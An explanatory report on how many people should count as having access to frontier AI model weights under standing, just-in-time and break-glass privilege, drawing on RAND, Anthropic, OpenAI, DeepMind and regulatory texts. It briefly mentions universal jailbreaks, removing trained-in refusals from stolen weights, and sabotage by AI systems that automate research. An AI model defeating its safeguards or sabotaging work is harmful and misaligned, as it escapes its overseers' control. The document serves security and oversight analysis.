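# Counting people with standing, just-in-time and break-glass access to frontier model weights

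## What a count of people with weight access measures

Model weights are the numerical parameters that an AI model learns from large amounts of data and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A headcount here is a stated number of people with access to a developer's weights, under some rule about who is included. Developers and outside assessors use headcounts as a rough gauge of how exposed a model is to theft from inside the company.

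A count of people with weight access depends mostly on the rule for who is included. At many technology companies, engineers have no permanent access to sensitive systems. They request it when a task requires it and lose it some hours later. Two people can honestly count the same staff on the same afternoon and get zero and several hundred, because one counts only people with permanent access and the other includes everyone who can request it.

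Model weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model.

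The thief also escapes the developer's control. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author explains that the developer's monitoring of its own service doesn't cover a model running elsewhere, that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in, and that a stolen copy can't be recalled. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

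### How the number of people became a security measure

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) recorded voluntary commitments by AI companies, including one to limit weight access "to those whose job function requires it". This criterion applies to each person separately and sets no limit on the total, so if four hundred people need access for their jobs, all four hundred qualify.

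Headcount became a target in its own right in RAND's report a year later. One of the report's urgent priorities for AI developers was to "reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights." RAND judged most of the listed measures feasible within about a year and said that developers had not yet fully implemented them. In the same list, RAND advised developers to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems. A headcount depends on that step, because people who aren't on the authorized list may be able to reach stray copies on laptops or forgotten servers.

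A developer can keep model weights in one access-controlled place and list who may access them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 follow-up to the earlier framework, contrasts weights with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, chat messages and people's memories. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of the people who know an idea that came up in conversation.

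RAND wants fewer people to have access to model weights because of the risk from insiders. Its report grades protection in five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Insiders enter at Level 3, alongside cybercrime syndicates and industrial spies, and RAND describes cutting the number of authorized people as a critical part of the defense at that level. An employee may steal the weights for money, under threats or out of conviction, and an intelligence service may have trained them before they applied for the job. Each person with access adds risk even if they are honest, because an outsider who takes over their laptop or credentials can get whatever they could.

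Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why the number of people with access matters. If each of *n* people has probability *p* of never leaking the weights, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − *p*ⁿ. For 50 people, each trusted at 98 percent, that chance is about 64 percent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve even that much confidence. At the time, hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

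At the same level of trust, 20 people give a 33 percent chance of a leak and 100 people give 87 percent. Cutting the list from 300 people to 200 lowers the chance only from 99.8 percent to 98.2, so on these assumptions modest cuts to a long list reduce the risk very little. Raising the trust in each person to 99.9 percent lowers the risk from 50 people to about 5 percent. The 98 percent trust figure is an illustration and Nevo called the estimate simplistic, so the result shows which way the risk moves but isn't a forecast. The formula also assumes that everyone counted in *n* can take the whole file, so it is important to know who belongs in *n*.

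The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed did not agree on a target. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The cost is real: model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study a model's internals all use the weights in their work. RAND's way through is to restrict what people can do with the weights as well as how many people can do it, and its Level 3 benchmark sets a separate ceiling for each kind of access:

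- 100 people may run code of their own on the weights through an interface that caps how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

A count of people with weight access is meaningful only if it states the kind of access. In the loosest sense, as Nevo remarked, everyone who uses a chatbot has access to its weights, through an interface that returns only the model's answers. For theft, the relevant people are those who can read or copy the weights, or who can run code on them freely enough to extract them.

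Directly after those limits, RAND adds the condition that "No one has persistent access". If nobody holds a permanent right, a count of permanent holders is zero, and any developer would meet the limits of 100, 50 and 20 however many engineers it employed. The limits constrain developers only if they cover people who get access from time to time. RAND does not say how to count those people, and its example of non-persistent access, permissions that need periodic renewal, could mean renewal every eight hours or every six months.

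### Standing, just-in-time and break-glass privilege

A *standing privilege* is the right to access the weights at any time without asking for approval.

A *just-in-time privilege* is an access right that is granted on request and expires after a set time. For example, an engineer who is investigating a fault in the model's servers submits a request with a reason. Once a colleague approves it, she has access for four hours. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a similar design, in which staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access. IBM's explainer *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) also applies the term to "nonhuman identities", the accounts under which software runs. A count of people leaves out those accounts, so it never includes everything that can read the weights.

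*Break-glass access*, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, is an emergency route that skips the normal approval but is meant to raise an alarm and lead to a review afterwards. If the service fails on a holiday and no approver answers, the engineer on call can use this route to get in at once, then explain why to the security team the next day. RAND's strictest security level, Level 5, would allow no alternative way to recover a lost key or escalate a request for access, even if the data would then be lost forever. A company would probably find that hard to accept for the copies of the weights that serve its paying customers.

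*Zero standing privilege* is the practice of giving people only temporary access to a sensitive system. Microsoft applies it to its online services under the name Zero Standing Access. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, its engineers by default have no access to customer content and no privileged access to the production environment, and they request temporary elevated access when they need it. These rules protect customer data and don't address AI weights, but a developer would use the same kind of access controls for weights.

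A policy of zero standing privilege can still leave some permanent access in place. Microsoft's *Understand the prerequisites for service team account creation* describes baseline accounts that keep permanent, read-only access to broad system metadata for routine troubleshooting, but give engineers no standing access to anything more sensitive. A developer can also truthfully report that no employee has standing access to its weights even if three hundred of them could get temporary access within hours.

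### From eligibility to use

Under a just-in-time system, a person passes through several stages on the way to the weights.

Access starts with eligibility. An *eligible person* is someone whose request for access could be approved under the present policy without a change of job. In Microsoft's system, an account can request elevated access only if it has a role that allows such requests for specific tasks. Most employees of a large company are therefore not eligible, and those who are count as eligible even if they have never requested access.

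The engineer then requests access, naming the system and usually giving a reason. An *approver*, a person who can approve someone else's request, decides whether to grant it. The *approval latency* is the time between the request and the decision. It could be seconds if software applies a rule, or a day if a manager reads each case.

Approval leads to a *grant*, a time-limited period of access for one person. An engineer who gets access on three separate days has had three grants but is still one person, so counting grants doesn't give the number of people with access. Microsoft limits both what its grants permit and how long they last.

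The last stage is use. The engineer either opens the weight files or finds the fault somewhere else and lets the grant expire unused. Lockbox, Microsoft's system for brokering such access, logs both the requests and what engineers then do, which makes it possible to tell whether a grant was used.

Break-glass access gives an engineer immediate access without approval. A *policy administrator* can change who is eligible for access, who approves it, or how long a grant lasts. This person may have neither access to the weights nor eligibility for it, yet still be able to give both to someone else.

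A headcount can come from any of these stages. The figures below are for a hypothetical developer with zero standing privilege and a few hundred engineers who work near the weights. One column is a snapshot and the other covers three months.

| Stage | People at noon on one Tuesday | People at any time in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a standing privilege | 0 | 0 |
| Are eligible | 240 | 252 |
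| Have asked for access | 9 | 70 |
| Have an approval | 7 | 64 |
| Hold a grant | 6 | 61 |
| Use the grant to open the weights | 4 | 41 |

At noon, two of the nine requests are still waiting for a decision, and one approved engineer has a grant that starts at two o'clock. The number of people eligible at any point in the quarter is slightly higher than the number eligible at noon, because people join and leave. The number who have held a grant during the quarter is ten times the number who hold one at noon. The developer could truthfully answer that 0, 4, 6, 41, 61, 240 or 252 people have access to its weights, depending on what it counts as access and over what period.

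The two figures are not equally useful. The 41 depends on the work done last quarter, and it would fall in a quiet quarter even if the same people could have stolen the weights. The 240 counts everyone the policy allows to ask for access, including many who never will. Neither figure counts the people who could take the weights unaided, because everyone in both groups needs approval first, except in an emergency.

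Most of the gap depends on whether the count includes an engineer who is eligible for access but doesn't have it now. If she asked while the approver was at his desk, she would have access within ten minutes.

Someone who can get access in ten minutes probably still belongs in the count if the concern is bribery, since whoever bribes her can wait. An attacker who hijacks her account can also file the request in her name. But unlike a colleague with standing access, she needs a second person's approval, leaves a record of her request, and has only a few hours to get a file that may be terabytes in size past any monitoring. How much these obstacles reduce the risk depends on whether the approver really examines the request, how long the grant lasts and whether anyone reads the log. In the hypothetical company, counting her and everyone like her raises the noon headcount from 6 to 240.

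## What developers and regulators have said about temporary access

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has explained in several documents since 2023 how an employee gets temporary access to its weights, but not how many employees could get it. The exact wording of these documents affects the count. At the hypothetical developer above, one phrase from them would cover nobody and a slightly longer one would cover 240 people.

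### Anthropic's approval system

In its 2023 post, Anthropic recommended a design in which "no person has persistent access to production-critical environments". It recommended the design for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and argued that even a young lab without a large company's resources could adopt it. Anthropic was still introducing the design internally at the time, so the quotation describes how the finished system should work and isn't evidence that nobody at Anthropic had permanent access in 2023.

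By May 2025 the company had a working system to report. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the safeguards it switched on with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against the misuse and theft of its more dangerous models. One of them is two-party control, which works as follows for an employee who needs the weights:

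1. She authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She gives a justification.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time she makes it.
4. Her permission lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically.

The third step rules out some weaker arrangements, such as a blanket approval that a manager signed months earlier, because somebody has to decide on the request when it comes in.

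In describing the procedure, Anthropic doesn't say who may submit or approve a request, or how long a permission lasts. The procedure applies to "any employee needing access to model weights", but the description doesn't show how many employees would be granted access, which could be 20 engineers or 2,000.

It is also unclear whether everyone had to follow the procedure. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to be done, but didn't say which controls had exceptions, so two-party control may have been one of them.

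Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, reports that a company-wide security drive that began in April reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to the places where the company keeps weights or customer data. This suggests that some accounts at Anthropic still had standing access three years after the original recommendation.

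That sentence supports less than it might seem to:

- Because of the "or", the human accounts in question may have reached customer data and never the weights.
- Anthropic gives no number from before or after the drive.
- The reduction is in accounts, and one engineer can have several, while an automated account may belong to nobody in particular.

A reader can conclude that standing access fell. Whether it fell to zero, and how many people can still get temporary access, remains open.

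### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic came closest to defining a countable group when it specified which employees its protections were not meant to stop. The definition appeared in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. That version took effect on May 14, 2025, and Anthropic reproduced the text that month in an appendix to its account of ASL-3.

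That policy divides insiders by their access to any system that processes model weights. A "sophisticated" insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access", while a "basic" insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access". Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 target.

Insiders count as sophisticated or basic according to their access to the weights, not their skill, so a junior researcher who can request access is a sophisticated insider and an expert hacker in the finance department who has no such access is a basic one.

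The definition puts people with permanent access and people who can request it in a single class, so a count based on it would include everyone eligible. The reduction in standing accounts wouldn't make that class smaller if the people who lost permanent access can still request it.

The two definitions overlap, though. An engineer who could request access but has no grant right now is sophisticated because she "can request" access, and also basic because she does not currently "have" any. At the hypothetical developer, this would be true of 234 of the 240 eligible people at noon. The sensible reading is that she is sophisticated, because otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect. But a developer that wanted a small number could defend the other reading from the text.

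"Can request" is also ambiguous. If the whole company can use the request form, all staff would count as sophisticated insiders, even those whose requests an approver would always refuse, and there would be no basic insiders. Anthropic presumably means people with some prospect of approval, which would bring its definition close to that of an eligible person.

The definition also covers more people than those who can copy the weight files, because it refers to *systems that process model weights*. A server that answers customers' prompts is such a system, so someone who maintains it can fall within the definition even without permission to open the files on it.

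### Why Anthropic left these insiders out

Before version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in version 3.4 (2026) still includes the company's explanation for widening the exclusion. ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people get hold of a model without safeguards and some of them use it to make weapons. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't significantly affect the risk.

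The company's other main concern at the time was AI systems that automate AI research. It argued that the danger there generally came from sabotage by the systems themselves and didn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

This claim is about how many people have access, but it doesn't give a number. "Relatively small" seems to mean small compared with the number of users who might try to jailbreak a public chatbot, and several thousand employees would fit that description. The argument also depends on what a thief does with the weights. An insider who sells them to one buyer adds few users, but a single insider who posts them online makes them available to everyone.

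RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic's similarly numbered ASL-3 is not meant to stop insiders who have access or can request it. A developer that reports meeting one standard has therefore not necessarily met the other.

### Two versions of the exclusion in one report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the attackers outside the ASL-3 target in Appendix 7.6, including "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process weights. Appendix 7.8 also puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and its footnote 46 defines them as people who either have persistent access or can request time-limited access.

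The passages are compatible if the "or" in Appendix 7.6 joins two separate groups. Sophisticated insiders would then include everyone who can request access, as in the footnote, and the words about persistent access would be redundant. But a reader who saw only Appendix 7.6 would probably think those words explain what "sophisticated" means. That reader would conclude that Anthropic aims to protect its weights against an engineer with temporary access, which the footnote contradicts.

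The difference is large at a developer that has abolished permanent access. These are the numbers for the hypothetical developer at noon, on the assumption that "can request" means eligible:

| Who falls in the class | People |
|---|---|
| Those who have persistent access | 0 |
| Those who have persistent access or a current grant | 6 |
| Those who have persistent access or can request time-limited access | 240 |

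The footnote is the better guide to what Anthropic means because it is an explicit definition and matches the 2025 policy. Anthropic also repeated it word for word two months later in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Between 2025 and 2026 Anthropic changed its reason for the exclusion. In the 2025 policy update, it held that the models didn't warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. Two-party control was already in place by then, and the same appendix lists the requirement that a second employee approve requests for weights. So Anthropic doesn't treat its approval step as enough to stop a determined employee who can request the weights. That is a reason to count eligible people even if they need a colleague's approval.

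In the April update, Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos Preview itself is occasionally given relatively sensitive internal access, which raises the risk of exposing sensitive data. A count of people would not include this access. The model works as an autonomous agent inside the company but has no permission to manage access controls, so in this report's terms it may hold some access but can't be a policy administrator.

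According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the next risk report by the security blog ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders are still out of scope and two-party approval is still a listed control. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, no longer defines insiders in its notes on the safety levels. According to those notes, the company now uses the levels only to describe present protections because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future protections. A reader who looks up "sophisticated insider" in the current policy will find only the change log's account of the 2025 decision. The definition is in the old version and in footnotes to the risk reports.

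Anthropic's policy recommends that any company whose AI can automate or dramatically speed up top-tier research should make a strong argument that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The standard would be the same whether an engineer has standing access or has to request it. Anthropic says the recommendation is for the whole industry and that it can't commit to following it alone.

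The only exact number of employees in the policy is in its rule on risk reports, which requires Anthropic to share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July the rule covered all staff with regular clearance, and the company narrowed it partly because it had grown. The number is unrelated to who can access the weights.

### The dispute over the size of the class

The 2025 definition gave no number, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out that the share of Anthropic's staff it covered was unknown. That share determines how much the exclusion matters. If 3 percent of employees can request access, Anthropic still aims to stop nearly all of its staff from stealing the weights, but if 60 percent can, it aims to stop only a minority.

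A later argument was about people who don't work for Anthropic. It began with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a cloud company that runs a model on its own machines has employees who maintain them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka took this to include teams at the companies that host the weights, and doubted that Anthropic could keep such a promise.

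Anthropic could avoid the problem by treating the cloud companies' employees as insiders. Many of them have access to systems that process model weights, so they would be *sophisticated* insiders and the promise would not cover them. Habryka objected that this excluded far more people than anyone would guess from the policy. He estimated 2,000 to 3,000, where readers had expected 50 to 100.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the company's partners had authorized access to model weights. He was also unconvinced that his reading of the policy was the unusual one, though he wasn't confident. Habryka agreed that almost nobody at the partners had *authorized* access but thought this was beside the point, because he understood the definition to cover anyone with physical or digital access to the machines.

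On this point, Karnofsky and Habryka were counting different groups, and each could be right about his own. A technician who can replace a drive in a data center has access to a machine that processes weights, but she may not be authorized to read anything on it, and may be unable to if the drive is encrypted. Habryka's group includes her, while Karnofsky's does not. The definition's wording supports Habryka, since it refers to access to systems and doesn't mention authorization. But counting every such technician gives a poor estimate of how many people could steal a usable copy of the weights.

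Habryka's figure is an outsider's estimate, and neither side produced a count from access records. After more discussion, he still thought hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to get at the weights, some of them clearly outside Anthropic. The original estimate of thousands also included people without a motive.

Much of the gap between 50 and 3,000 therefore comes from the staff of cloud providers, who would be counted whether Anthropic's own engineers had permanent rights or four-hour grants. It is a mistake to quote the 3,000 as the number of Anthropic employees who can request the weights.

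In 2025 Anthropic listed the controls it requires of third-party partners that host its models, including protections against insider threats, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. The number of employees who could obtain that approval would have to come from each partner. Counting them is also getting harder. In its August report, as summarized by ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that protecting the weights will become more difficult, partly because of the spread of its computing across providers with uneven security.

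### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described a comparable system in a June 2024 post about the security of its research infrastructure. An internal service called AccessManager sends each request for a sensitive resource to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one party. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set time unless someone renews them.

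Renewal matters for a count. An engineer who can renew a one-week grant every week with little scrutiny has access all year, though OpenAI could still correctly call her access temporary. Its post doesn't give the length of a grant or the requirements for renewing one.

AccessManager also shows why "can request" is a loose criterion. Employees could search the service for a resource, and OpenAI's GPT-4 would suggest a role that gave access to it. Being able to find the weights in such a service and request access doesn't make someone eligible.

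Google DeepMind took a slightly different approach in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024. One of the framework's security levels would stop people outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own, with time-limited exceptions. Members of the core team could keep unilateral access at that level, so a count of exceptions would miss all of them. The framework set out levels of protection to be matched to future capabilities, so it doesn't describe who had access in 2024.

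### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. In the security appendix, signatories commit to authorizing "only required software and persons" for access to model parameters, enforcing this with multi-factor authentication and auditing it at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same objective.

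The Code does not specify whether an eligible engineer counts as authorized before anyone has approved her request. An auditor who lists the grants in force on the day of the visit would find six people at the hypothetical developer, and perhaps none on a Sunday. An auditor who reviews the policy on who may have access would find 240. Both could report that they had audited the authorized persons, but only the second would have checked whether those 240 engineers need access.

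Another measure in the same appendix comes closer to covering the eligible group. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or *might reasonably obtain*, access to unreleased model parameters, and on those with access to the systems that manage that access, which includes policy administrators. To carry out these checks, a developer needs a list of people who could get access as well as those who have it. But the measure is about whom to vet and has no rule for turning the list into a headcount. The list also isn't public.

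Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Employees are internal parties, so the framework has to cover them as well as outside attackers. Anthropic says in its February report that it handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports aren't the only place to look for its statements on the subject.

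SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach, but not to report how many people have access. It has no category for people who could get access on request. A developer could describe its approval procedure in full, including security keys, second approvers and automatic expiry, without saying whether the procedure is open to 20 people or 2,000.

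## Deciding which people to count

Which people to count depends on the kind of theft the headcount is meant to measure. Someone who hijacks an engineer's laptop gets whatever access the engineer has at that moment, but an engineer who has taken a bribe can wait weeks for a believable reason to request access. Counting only the people who have access at a given moment may therefore work for hijacked laptops but can badly understate the danger from bribery.

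Take a second invented developer, where a few people still have permanent access. It has 1,500 employees:

- 4 people hold a standing privilege.
- 120 other engineers are eligible for a grant, and 45 of them held one last quarter.
- 5 people can use break-glass access. Of these, 3 also hold a standing privilege and 2 are in no other group.
- 6 people are policy administrators. Of these, 2 also hold a standing privilege and 4 are in no other group.

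Nobody used break-glass access last quarter, and nobody joined, left or changed jobs. The developer could report any of five headcounts:

| Who belongs in the count | People | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | 4 | Who has access all the time? |
| Standing and break-glass holders | 6 | Who can get in today without anyone's approval? |
| The same 6 and all other eligible people | 126 | Who could get in under the present policy? |
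| The same 126 and all other policy administrators | 130 | Who could get in, if we include people who can change the policy? |
| Everyone who held a standing privilege or a grant last quarter | 49 | Who had the chance to take the weights last quarter? |

The four groups add up to 135 instead of 130 because some standing holders are also in one or two of the other groups.

### People who can get in without approval

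The narrowest rule counts only the 4 people with standing access. It fits the case of a thief who takes over an employee's account and acts immediately, because an account with standing access gives the thief access at any hour.

CircleCI, which runs automated software builds and tests for customers, described a theft of this kind in its report on a security incident in January 2023. Malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, which let the thief impersonate the engineer from another location. The engineer could generate access tokens for production systems as part of their regular duties, and the thief used that ability to copy customer data.

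The engineer's ability to create credentials mattered as much as any access the engineer already had. The count of people with standing access should include any employee who can issue herself a credential for the weights without asking anyone, even if she has no such credential today.

The narrow rule also leaves out people who have a grant at the moment of the theft. Until her grant expires, an engineer is as useful to a laptop thief as someone with standing access. At the invented developer, the number of people with active grants changed from hour to hour last quarter but stayed between 4 and 49.

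The number of people to count rises if the thief keeps access to the laptop. The CircleCI laptop was compromised on December 16, and the company had worked out the scope of the intrusion by January 4. In nearly three weeks, many engineers eligible for temporary access would request it at least once, and malware could remain on the laptop until they did.

Some defenses make a stolen session less useful without changing the number of people who have access. Anthropic reported in February that its privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour, and that its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. The thief in the CircleCI case would have faced both restrictions.

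Limiting standing access to a few people doesn't make theft unlikely. In 2022 a hacker stole encrypted credentials from LastPass, which makes a password manager. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the company thought the decryption keys were safe because they were in the password vaults of four senior employees, outside the area the hacker had reached. The hacker then targeted one of the four, an engineer. According to LastPass's account, quoted by Computer Weekly, the hacker broke into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in third-party media software and installed a program to record keystrokes.

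The breach exposed the data of 1.6 million users, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company £1,228,283 (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). LastPass would have scored very well on a count of people with the keys. Cutting a list to four people leaves an attacker with fewer targets, but an attacker who learns their names knows exactly whom to target. The company then has to protect those four much better than everyone else, including at home.

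Adding the break-glass holders raises the count from 4 to 6. Either of these two people could get access to the weights without waiting for a colleague. The alarm makes them easier to catch than a standing holder, though perhaps only after they have started copying. The count of 6 is better when the threat is an insider who acts alone and doesn't plan to keep the job.

These two belong in the count even if nobody used break-glass access last quarter, because the count covers everyone who has access, however often they use it. A thief who stole one of the emergency credentials could still use it.

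### People who could get a grant

Counting everyone eligible for access raises the number from 6 to 126. This count measures the threat from a patient insider, such as a spy, a bribed employee or someone being blackmailed. An insider can work normally until a fault in the model's servers gives her a good reason to request access, and her request will look like any other.

The security company Abnormal AI argues that eligibility is a kind of permanent privilege. If an account can become an administrator whenever its owner wants, an attacker who takes it over needs only one more click to become one too. The company also thinks eligible people are easier to overlook, because access reviews usually cover those who have administrator rights today.

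As Abnormal AI itself says, its argument is strongest where a grant has no approval step, time limit or extra authentication. Some real systems allow such grants. In Microsoft's Entra service, which companies use to manage accounts, an "eligible" administrator must activate their role before using it. The customer decides whether activation needs another person's approval.

If the invented developer turned approval off, its 120 eligible engineers could all let themselves in. They would then belong in the same count as the break-glass holders, and the number of people who could get in without approval would rise from 6 to 126. With approval on, an engineer has to deceive or recruit a colleague, so she should not be counted as a standing holder.

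US regulators already use a broad definition of access for dangerous pathogens and toxins. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines people as having access if they possess the material or have "the ability to gain possession" of it. A lab worker with a key to the freezer would count even if she never opened it. Everyone with access needs federal approval after a security risk assessment, and the approval lasts at most three years.

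This is a good precedent for counting 6 people instead of 4, since a break-glass holder is much like the worker with the key. It is weaker support for counting 126, because the lab worker can open the freezer by herself, while an eligible engineer has to wait for somebody to approve her request. The rule doesn't cover that situation, and a lawyer could argue that the engineer gains the ability only when the approval arrives.

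Export law takes the opposite approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains when somebody has "released" controlled technology to a foreign national. Seeing a piece of equipment isn't a release if the viewer learns nothing about the technology from it. Potential access isn't a release either, because "such access, by definition, does not reveal technology or software," as the law firm Akin Gump quotes the bureau.

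By that reasoning, the 75 eligible engineers who had no grant last quarter had no access to the weights. But the export rule is for deciding whether a disclosure has taken place and therefore needed a license, while the pathogen rule is for deciding whom to vet before anything goes wrong. A headcount of people who might steal model weights has the same purpose as the pathogen rule, so it should include people with potential access.

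Even export regulators hadn't settled the matter. Akin Gump pointed out that the State Department used the same wording for arms exports but had historically treated potential access differently. Two departments could therefore have disagreed about whether the same engineer had received anything.

### People who had access during a period

The count of 49 is the 4 standing holders plus the 45 engineers who held a grant last quarter. It is the right list for an investigation. If a copy of the weights turned up online and evidence showed it had leaked last quarter, investigators would probably start with these 49 people and their accounts.

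The number of people who held a grant during a past period is a poor measure of future risk, since an engineer who had no grant last quarter may get one tomorrow. The count also depends on the length of the period. It might be 10 over one day and close to 124 over two years, with no change in who is allowed to request access. A developer that wants a low number could choose a short period.

The count of 49 excludes the two break-glass holders outside the other groups, because they never used their emergency access. It also excludes the four policy administrators, because none of them changed the policy and then gave themselves a grant. An administrator who did so would be counted, unless she also tampered with the records.

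The period count is most useful when compared with the count of eligible people. Of the 120 eligible engineers, 75 held no grant last quarter. Some may be on call for rare faults, but others may have kept their eligibility from an old project. If the developer removed 50 of the 75 from the eligible list, the broader count would fall from 126 to 76 without interrupting any work that needed the weights that quarter.

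### People who could change the policy

A policy administrator manages the access system, so she could add herself to the eligible list, switch off the approval step or make a friend the approver. An outsider who takes over her account could do the same. Counting the 4 administrators who are in no other group raises the total from 126 to 130.

These people can be hard to recognize from their job titles. Some are easy to identify, such as the "privileged role administrators" in Microsoft Entra, who can make other users eligible for administrator roles. But a company can also give a role to a whole group of users. Practical 365's *Understand PIM to Maximize Its Productivity*, a guide to Microsoft's tool for temporary access, shows that the group's owner can then give others the role by adding them to the group. The owner is therefore a policy administrator in practice, even if the company doesn't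 think of her as one.

US nuclear power plants have to check the trustworthiness of some people who never enter protected areas, as well as those who do. According to eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the vetting program covers anyone whose duties let them harm safety or security electronically, including remotely, and the officials who review other people's access.

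Deciding where to stop is harder. Someone appoints the policy administrators, and someone else runs the servers the access system depends on. The chief executive could order any of them to change the policy. A count of everyone with some influence over the policy would include much of senior management, and readers would learn little from it about theft.

A workable limit is to count only people who could change the access policy with their current permissions. A chief executive without administrator rights is not counted, because she would have to persuade an administrator to make the change. If the access system requires two administrators for every policy change, no administrator could give herself access alone, and the developer should say so next to the number.

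Approvers don't add to these headcounts unless they are also in one of the other groups. An approver can let in somebody else, but she can let herself in only if she is eligible and the system accepts her approval of her own request. Otherwise, a dishonest approver needs an eligible accomplice, who is already among the 126. Approvers do affect how much protection the approval step provides.

### Why one number isn't enough

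The main objection to counting eligible people is that developers get no credit for removing permanent access. Suppose the 120 engineers at the invented developer used to have standing privileges, and the company replaced these with temporary grants that a colleague must approve. That would be a real improvement, though probably unpopular and expensive, but the count of people who could get in would stay at 126.

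Nevo's formula for the chance of a leak gives a rough idea of what the count would miss. If all 126 people can take the weights alone and each has a 98 percent chance of never leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 92 percent. If the approval step makes a leak ten times less likely for each of the 120 engineers, raising their individual chance of never leaking the weights to 99.8 percent, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 30 percent. The tenfold improvement is an assumption, and a careless approver might provide much less, but the headcount would be 126 however many leaks the approver stopped.

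The ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach in which a hacker stole the personal information of 6.6 million people. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found, among other things, that Capita hadn't used controls such as just-in-time access, and that this helped the attacker gain higher privileges. Capita had other failings too, so the case doesn't show how much temporary access alone would have helped. But the regulator treated permanent privileges as a security failure, and a measure that ignores their removal would give developers little reason to remove them.

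Counting only standing holders creates the opposite problem. If the invented developer moved its last 4 standing holders to temporary grants, its count would fall to zero. But 126 people could still access the weights under the policy, including 5 who could use break-glass access without approval.

The solution is to report both how many people can get in without approval and how many could get in altogether under the present policy. For the invented developer, these numbers are 6 and 126. Before it introduced temporary grants, they were 126 and 126, so the improvement is visible. After the last standing holders lose their permanent access, the numbers are 5 and 126, which correctly shows a modest change.

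Policy administrators are best counted separately, as "and 4 others who could change the policy". Including them in the second number would mix people who need an approval with people who need to rewrite a rule. Leaving them out would hide four people who may be able to get access more easily than most of the 126.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US security clearance system, published a similar pair of numbers in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On October 1, 2019, 2,949,756 people were eligible for access to classified information and had it. Another 1,294,181 were eligible but would not get access until a need arose, for a total of 4,243,937.

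The two groups can grow at different rates. During that year, the number of people with access rose by 2.7 percent, while the number who were eligible without access rose by 7.6 percent. Counting only people with access would have left out more than half of the 169,122 additional cleared people.

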